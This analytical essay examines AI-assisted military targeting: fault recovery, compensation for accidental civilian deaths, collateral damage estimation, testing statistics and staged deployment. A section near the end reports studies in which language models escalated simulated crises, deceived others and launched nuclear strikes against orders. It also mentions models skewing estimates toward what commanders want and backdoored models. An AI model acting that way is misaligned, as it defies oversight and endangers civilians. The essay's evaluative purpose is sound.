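In a hypothetical campaign, software recommends 1,000 buildings as targets. Commanders have approved 300 of them when an analyst finds that a supposed barracks is now a produce market. She discovers that a recent software update removed the dates from old records, making ten-year-old information look current. Nobody yet knows how many targets the update affected.

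She calls a halt. Aircraft on their way to listed targets turn back or wait, and staff hold the approved targets and stop approving new ones. Technicians save the software, its data and its logs before anyone installs a repair, since a hurried correction could erase the evidence of what went wrong. Within an hour, the logs show that the faulty version had handled 600 of the 1,000 targets:

| Status when the fault is found | All targets | Handled by the faulty version | What happens to those |
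|---|---|---|---|
| Already struck | 100 | 60 | Cancel any second strike, look for civilian harm |
| Aircraft on the way | 20 | 12 | Turn back, then recheck first |
| Approved and waiting | 180 | 108 | Withdraw approval, then recheck |
| Not yet approved | 700 | 420 | Recheck before any approval |

When a fault is found, withdrawing approval for a strike is safer than pausing the strike, because a paused strike may resume when a timer runs out or a new shift arrives. After a withdrawal, the strike can go ahead only if someone who knows about the fault approves it again.

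Analysts then examine each affected building using recent images and a separate map, without seeing the old label. If each check takes an hour, the 120 approved targets that have not been struck take 120 hours. Fifteen practised analysts can finish in one eight-hour shift, but if only five people still have the skill, they need three shifts. The 420 unapproved targets would take the larger team another three and a half shifts. A separate group has to start on the 60 struck buildings at once, because survivors may need help.

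Suppose that 12 of the 120 are wrong. At the same rate, about six of the 60 buildings already struck were wrong too, so investigators can roughly estimate the number of mistakes before any complaint arrives.

The 400 targets that the faulty version did not handle can go back into use sooner, but the staff should first test the logs by rechecking a random sample of 40. If they find no errors, the logs are probably not badly wrong, though some of the 400 targets could still be mistaken. If 27 were, a sample of 40 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

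The commander, the military lawyers and every other headquarters using the same version need to know about the fault immediately. Those headquarters may have the same error in their lists, and they can act on the version number without learning anything secret about the targets. The supplier needs the technical details. Higher command should receive the number of suspect strikes and a date for the results of the harm inquiry. The families of anyone killed by mistake should eventually hear what happened.

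### Accidental harm and compensation

Even if the inquiry in this example confirmed that six strikes killed civilians, the families might have no legal claim. Crootof argues that this is the normal position after an accident in war. Criminal law punishes people for war crimes only if they acted wilfully, which in her account can include recklessness. A state is responsible under international law only if it committed a wrongful act. She considers these standards appropriate, but together they leave accidents uncovered, and neither international nor domestic law gives the victims a remedy. Even when a court convicts someone, the victims may receive nothing.

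Private suppliers add little pressure to make systems safer. Crootof notes that military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects.

She wants new mechanisms to compensate harmed civilians and make armed forces more accountable for accidents. These would give victims formal recognition and some redress, and give institutions an incentive to take more care, one that a careless leader would find harder to remove. She does not expect them to prevent war crimes or end accidents. The United States has sometimes made voluntary payments, as it did after Kunduz, but these do not give future victims' families a right to compensation.

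The money alone would be a weak incentive. Paying $1 million for each of the 156 people whom the local prosecutor counted among the dead at Minab would cost $156 million, about 0.01 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that Trump requested for defence in 2027. The inquiry into each claim might matter more. If families had to prove only that a strike killed their relatives, not that anyone was at fault, officials would have to establish who died. Their records would provide much of the evidence missing from the Somalia and Gaza cases. A no-fault system would also fit well with confidential reporting, since a family could receive payment without anyone having to punish the analyst who reported the mistake.

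Requiring a government to pay for each confirmed death gives it a reason to confirm fewer. Secret evidence and fighting would make many claims hard to check, and a rich state might come to treat payment as permission to kill. Having an independent body decide the claims would reduce the effect of the government's incentive to undercount, but states would have to agree to give that body access.

Another reply is that none of this is a problem with AI, because human accidents in war already go unpunished. The record largely supports that claim about human accidents. The American inquiries into the Vincennes, the Tornado, Kunduz and Kabul found no war crimes, though Kunduz reportedly led to some discipline. Critics who would ban targeting software because nobody goes to prison for its errors would also have to object to much of ordinary warfare.

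Crootof accepts most of this. She begins her argument with Kunduz and Kabul and thinks blaming the technology for Minab would be a mistake. The reply therefore shows that the gap is older than AI, which strengthens her case for compensation that covers both human and machine errors.

AI could still widen the gap, because recklessness depends on what a person knew, and software can divide that knowledge among people who each have an excuse. In the Minab case, an analyst could say he expected Maven to flag old records, and Palantir has said the government was responsible for the data. Logs could narrow the gap by showing who saw a warning and approved the target anyway, but only if the armed forces keep them and let investigators read them.

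## What testing and harm estimates can predict

A fallback procedure helps once staff know that something is wrong, but before a strike commanders have to rely on forecasts. They receive a collateral damage estimate of the likely harm to civilians near the target, and may receive test results showing how often an AI system makes mistakes. Either forecast can be sound without showing that the target is a school.

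### How a collateral damage estimate works

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method. Some details may have changed, because later editions have replaced it, including one from July 2024 cited in a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026). Students on that course qualify as analysts in five days.

An analyst needs the target's outline and function, a map of the buildings around it, figures for how many people such buildings usually hold, and a choice of weapon. The estimate then goes through up to five levels. At the first level, the analyst draws a zone around the target wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If the zone contains no civilian or protected object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the analyst tries smaller zones, first for guided weapons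 in general, then for one particular weapon, then for that weapon with a fuse that makes it explode underground or inside the target. Each level reduces the expected harm but adds restrictions on how the crew may attack.

People can still be hurt when the estimate is "low". For the first three levels, the edge of the zone is where a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

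If civilian buildings remain inside the smallest zone, or if civilians also use the target itself, the analyst goes on to the fifth level and estimates casualties for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 0.25 if only the outer half of the weapon's radius reaches their building.

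The clinic across the lane from the invented warehouse in the river town has two floors, each 100 by 60 feet, for a total of 12,000 square feet. Half of that area lies within the radius. If the clinic holds eight people per 1,000 square feet by day and two by night, the estimate is 12 casualties by day (6 × 8 × 0.25) and 3 by night. A commander whose limit is five could attack only at night.

If the inner half of the radius touched any part of the clinic, the factor would be 1, and the same calculation would give 48 and 12. Moving the aimpoint a few feet can therefore cut the estimate by three quarters, although the real danger changes gradually. Under the instruction, staff must never present the result as a precise "casualty count".

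The method allows for some uncertainty by combining the weapon's delivery error with the error in the target's measured position. It squares the two errors, adds them and takes the square root. If nine weapons in ten land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the measured position is within 8 metres of the true one nine times in ten, the combined error is 10 metres. The calculation does not include the chance that the record is wrong about what the building is.

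### A correct estimate for the wrong building

The instruction first asks whether the target has been positively identified, and the process stops if it has not. The 2015 edition reworded that question to show that identification is not primarily the responsibility of the analyst, who confirms that somebody else has done it. A footnote on the same page states that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff knew that the main cause of these incidents lay outside the calculation.

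Nobody has published the harm estimate for the school in Minab. The 2015 method counts the people inside a target only if the target's record shows some civilian use or the presence of human shields. Suppose a school has 10,000 square feet of floor and holds 15 people per 1,000 square feet by day. If it were recorded as a civilian building, it would add 150 people to the estimate. If it were wrongly recorded as a naval facility, it would add none, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

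The method has gaps even when the target is correct. It assumes that weapons work as designed, and it leaves out passers-by and cars whose presence nobody can predict, as well as explosions that the strike sets off. It requires no estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, including those on gunships like the one at Kunduz. In dynamic targeting, a controller or aircrew may make a quick spoken estimate, which the instruction calls a "degraded mode".

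Several of these gaps mattered in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017, when an American aircraft bombed a building to kill two snipers on its second floor and more than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State, Defense Daily reports. Bad weather had blocked video surveillance of the building for two days. Staff skipped even the quick estimate because Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of the building and earlier observation had suggested civilians were unlikely to be inside. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside and would have refused the strike if he had known. A formal estimate might have prompted someone to ask who was inside, but it would have left out the explosives.

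### Whether anyone has checked the estimates

A study for the Joint Staff recommended in 2010 that harm estimates be compared with the actual harm, and Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* made the case again in 2018. Larry Lewis, who worked on both, and his co-author wrote that the formal process for estimating harm "has never been calibrated with real world data" to test how well it predicts results.

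The Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. Both statements could be true even if nobody compares predicted deaths with the number investigators later find, because engineers can correct a bomb's blast radius after each war without that comparison. No such comparison appears to be public. The Pentagon also hasn't released any evidence on how well its standard software for these estimates reduces civilian casualties. Lewis told Defense Daily in early 2021 that the checks had not happened because nobody was responsible for them and they had no dedicated resources.

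A useful study could start with strikes on buildings, where Lewis sees a systematic problem of unanticipated civilian deaths. Suppose a command has records of 400 such strikes for which analysts estimated zero civilian deaths. It picks 100 at random, sends investigators to the sites and finds that civilians died at 12 of them. Strikes with an estimate of zero would then have roughly a 12 per cent chance of killing a civilian, with a plausible range of 7 to 20 per cent. A commander could use that figure the next time an analyst reported zero. The study might also find that the method overestimates harm in some situations, which would let commanders drop restrictions that protect nobody.

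The investigators would have to visit the sites because aerial video misses many of the dead. CNA's *Lessons From Mosul and Raqqa* (2024) urges armed forces not to dismiss outside allegations just because military sources cannot verify them. It treats low official casualty counts as a sign of wider difficulty in anticipating harm. Just Security suggests using AI to learn from data on past strikes. This could improve harm estimates if the data included findings from site visits.

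### What a clean test shows

Even under ideal conditions, tests of AI have a statistical limit. Suppose testers show a system 300 buildings it has never seen, and it identifies all of them correctly. A system with a 1 per cent error rate would do this about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049), and a system with a higher error rate would do it less often. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

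The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of trials without an error. For 300 trials, the limit is 1 per cent, or up to ten wrong targets on a list of 1,000. The true number may be zero, but the testers cannot establish that from this test. If the system makes one error in the 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. To lower the limit to one wrong target in 1,000, the testers would need 3,000 trials without an error.

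The rule requires independent trials. If the 300 buildings stand in only ten villages, and the system tends to get a whole village right or wrong, the test is closer to ten trials than 300. Ten trials without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26 per cent. A report that gives the number of images but not the number of places can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Why war differs from the test

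The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Arthur Holland Michel, quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the data developers used to build and test a system. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with aerial pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Maven's models had the same problem when they were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

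A small share of unfamiliar targets can account for most of the errors. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 targets on a list are in terrain like the test terrain, where the error rate is 1 per cent, and the other 200 are in a new region, where the rate is 20 per cent. About 48 of the targets will be wrong, 40 of them in the new region. A commander relying on the test result would have expected about ten.

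People also change their behaviour. Probasco and colleagues note that models which had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War changes habits more abruptly. Families may move into a factory for shelter, or volunteers may load vans at night to avoid air strikes. A system trained on peacetime data could mistake either for military activity, even though its software and sensors work as they did in the test.

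An enemy will also look for cases the system gets wrong. In a trial by DARPA, the US defence research agency, Marines evaded a person-detector with tricks such as hiding under a cardboard box. Random trials measure the average error rate, but an opponent who finds one reliable trick can use it every time. An opponent who can make a civilian truck look like a missile launcher may not need to fool the software often.

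Testers can catch some faults with little effort by rerunning an old set of trials after each update. But if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes that set, the trials no longer show how it handles something new. Testers therefore need to keep some cases hidden from the developers and replace them regularly.

### Language models in military tasks

Wood and colleagues' distinction between types of military AI also matters for interpreting test results. A good score for software that detects vehicles is no evidence of how well a language model will explain what those vehicles are doing.

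Language models are harder to test because people can use them for so many tasks. Probasco and colleagues describe early products that vendors presented as something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, look up facts, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. Each task would need its own trials. Three hundred trials of summarizing reports without an error would not support using the same model to identify units. Users who talk to the model as if to a colleague are also likely to try tasks that nobody has tested.

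Researchers have paid particular attention to whether language models escalate crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for simulated nations. Their options ranged from trade negotiations to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and a separate "world model" generated the consequences. All five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often overall, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, sometimes suddenly.

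In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. Models deceived others without instructions to do so and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not reduce these risks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which advanced models were strongly biased towards escalation when time was short.

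The experiments show that AI models can behave this way, but they are weak evidence of how often a current model would do so in a headquarters, partly because developers have since replaced most of the models tested. The simulated consequences may also be unrealistic. Probasco and colleagues note that researchers have adequately validated few combat simulations apart from those based on physics, and a diplomatic crisis depends less on physics than a battle does. An escalation rate is hard to interpret without a rate for human officers in the same scenario.

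A targeting staff is more likely to ask a language model to summarize a folder than to decide whether to start a war. For summaries, the model's consistency and stated confidence matter more, and both are fairly easy to measure.

A model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. To test consistency, staff can submit one folder 20 times. Suppose the model calls the warehouse a drone depot 14 times and a food store six times. An analyst who asks once will see one fluent paragraph and no sign of the disagreement. Asking three times would reveal it about 63 per cent of the time. If all 20 answers agree, the model is stable but may still be wrong, because every answer may repeat the same outdated record. Repeated human review failed at Minab because of the same problem, known as common-cause failure.

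Staff can test a model's stated confidence by checking how many of the answers it marked as 90 per cent certain were right. If 150 of 200 were right, the true accuracy is about 75 per cent, give or take six points. Among 1,000 targets marked 90 per cent certain, a commander would expect 100 to be wrong, but about 250 would be. Staff can correct for this by treating the model's "90" as 75, until an update or a new region changes how often those answers are right.

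Another possible fault is that a system skews its answers toward what users want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system might understate collateral damage if an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. A tester could submit the same folder twice, once with a note that the commander is eager to strike and once with a note that he is doubtful. The system should give the same expected casualties both times.

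### Matching the safeguard to the harm

Planners can estimate the probability of some harms. They know how widely a type of bomb scatters, and after enough trials they can estimate how often a detector fails in terrain similar to where it was tested. They can then set a limit on errors and work out what the other safeguards must achieve. If the software is likely to get ten targets in 1,000 wrong and the commander will accept one, later checks must catch nine errors in ten, using evidence that the software did not use.

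A reliable rate does not predict the result in an individual case. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin. After thousands of tosses, an observer can be almost certain that heads comes up half the time and still be unable to predict the next toss. Similarly, a low error rate for a list of buildings does not show which ones were listed wrongly.

Planners can name other harms but cannot measure them in advance. They know that an enemy may try to deceive a detector, that someone may have tampered with a model, and that explosives may be hidden in a house. A percentage for any of these would be a guess. The better response is to introduce the software in stages, so that the first mistakes occur where they do the least damage. An invented plan for a new region might look like this:

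| Stage | What the software does | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Assesses 300 places in the region whose use is known | No civilian site labelled military |
| Silent running | Works on live data, but staff do not see its output | Its errors stay within the limit when staff compare results |
| Isolated sites | Proposes up to 20 military sites a day, far from homes | No wrong target in 300 proposals |
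| Towns | Proposes targets near civilians | Daily rechecks stay within the limit |

In the third stage, people check every proposal against a separate source before anyone approves it, so the software's errors should become near misses. If the software gets 2 per cent of proposals wrong, there is about a 95 per cent chance that checking 150 will expose at least one error. If it gets 0.5 per cent wrong, there is still about a 22 per cent chance that checking 300 will expose none, so the checks must continue in the fourth stage. The software should return to the first stage after an update or a move to new terrain.

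The stages cannot remove every named harm. A tampered model may behave well until a particular signal appears, and an enemy may save a trick for the day of a large attack. Staff should not use the system for a task if a wrong answer could kill people and they have no independent way to check it. They can often still use it for other tasks. For example, a language model that is too unreliable to identify a building as a barracks can still search for evidence that the building is a school, provided that staff never treat an empty result as clearance.

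Finally, Perrow's theory implies that planners should expect complex, fast systems to cause harms that nobody has thought of. Testing against a list of known faults will not find these. The Brookings commentary recommends red teaming, in which testers play a hostile opponent, and this can reveal some of them in advance. For the rest, planners can limit how far a failure spreads before somebody notices. If a force strikes 1,000 of the software's targets on the first day before it examines the results on the ground, an unforeseen fault could affect all 1,000 strikes. Examining the results after the first 20 strikes would limit the fault to those 20.

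Monitoring for unforeseen harm has to start from outcomes, because nobody knows which cause to look for. Staff can track reports of civilian deaths, strikes that crews called off, and cases where an analyst disagreed with the software. A sudden rise in any of these is a reason to stop and investigate, even if staff have ruled out every known fault.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that the US defence authorization act for 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. They want more money for testing before the framework is ready, including trials on simulated "military ranges" that reproduce time pressure and the risk of escalation. Such trials would be more realistic than testing on a set of pictures, though they could include only surprises their designers had thought of.

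### Whether waiting costs lives

A serious objection to further testing is that every stage takes time, and people die in the meantime. If the software makes fewer mistakes than analysts do, a commander who waits for more tests is choosing to keep the worse method. A simple calculation shows when this objection holds.

Suppose that a force makes 500 strikes a month and that its analysts get 4 per cent of the targets wrong, or 20 a month. If the software would get 2 per cent wrong in the new region, each month of waiting leads to 10 more wrong strikes than using it would. If it would get 8 per cent wrong, using it immediately adds 20 wrong strikes a month. With these figures, immediate use reduces the expected number of wrong strikes in the first month only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the software's error rate is the lower one.

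A month of testing can be worthwhile even when a targeting system will probably reduce wrong strikes. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of preventing 10 a month and a 20 per cent chance of causing 20 more. Using it immediately would prevent an average of four wrong strikes in the first month (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). A test that reliably exposed a bad system would delay that benefit, but would then prevent an average of four more wrong strikes in each later month than immediate use would (0.2 × 20). That would make up for the delay within a month of the test ending. The case for testing would be weaker if the force could quickly identify a bad system from its strikes, but targeting staff often do not learn who was in a building.

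The objection also depends on the number of strikes staying the same. If the software doubles that number, halving the error rate still leaves 20 wrong strikes a month.

The objection is strongest where people are under attack. In Mosul, delay would have left Iraqi troops exposed to two snipers at close range. The commander could still choose the weapon, and his staff usually reserved bombs designed to cause less collateral damage for attacks on protected buildings. John Emery, a scholar who criticized the strike to Defense Daily, argued that due care required the smallest possible munition, even if it might not destroy the target. But if the planted explosives caused most of the deaths, a smaller bomb might have set them off too.

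The US Army has since distinguished between urgent and less urgent cases when using the Patriot. According to Brookings, the Army's manual allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly ones. Crews typically leave the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, because a delay of a few seconds can kill people below. This is a sensible way to limit automation, but it depends on the computer classifying the target correctly. Crews also typically use automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, and in 2003 the computer misclassified the Tornado as one.
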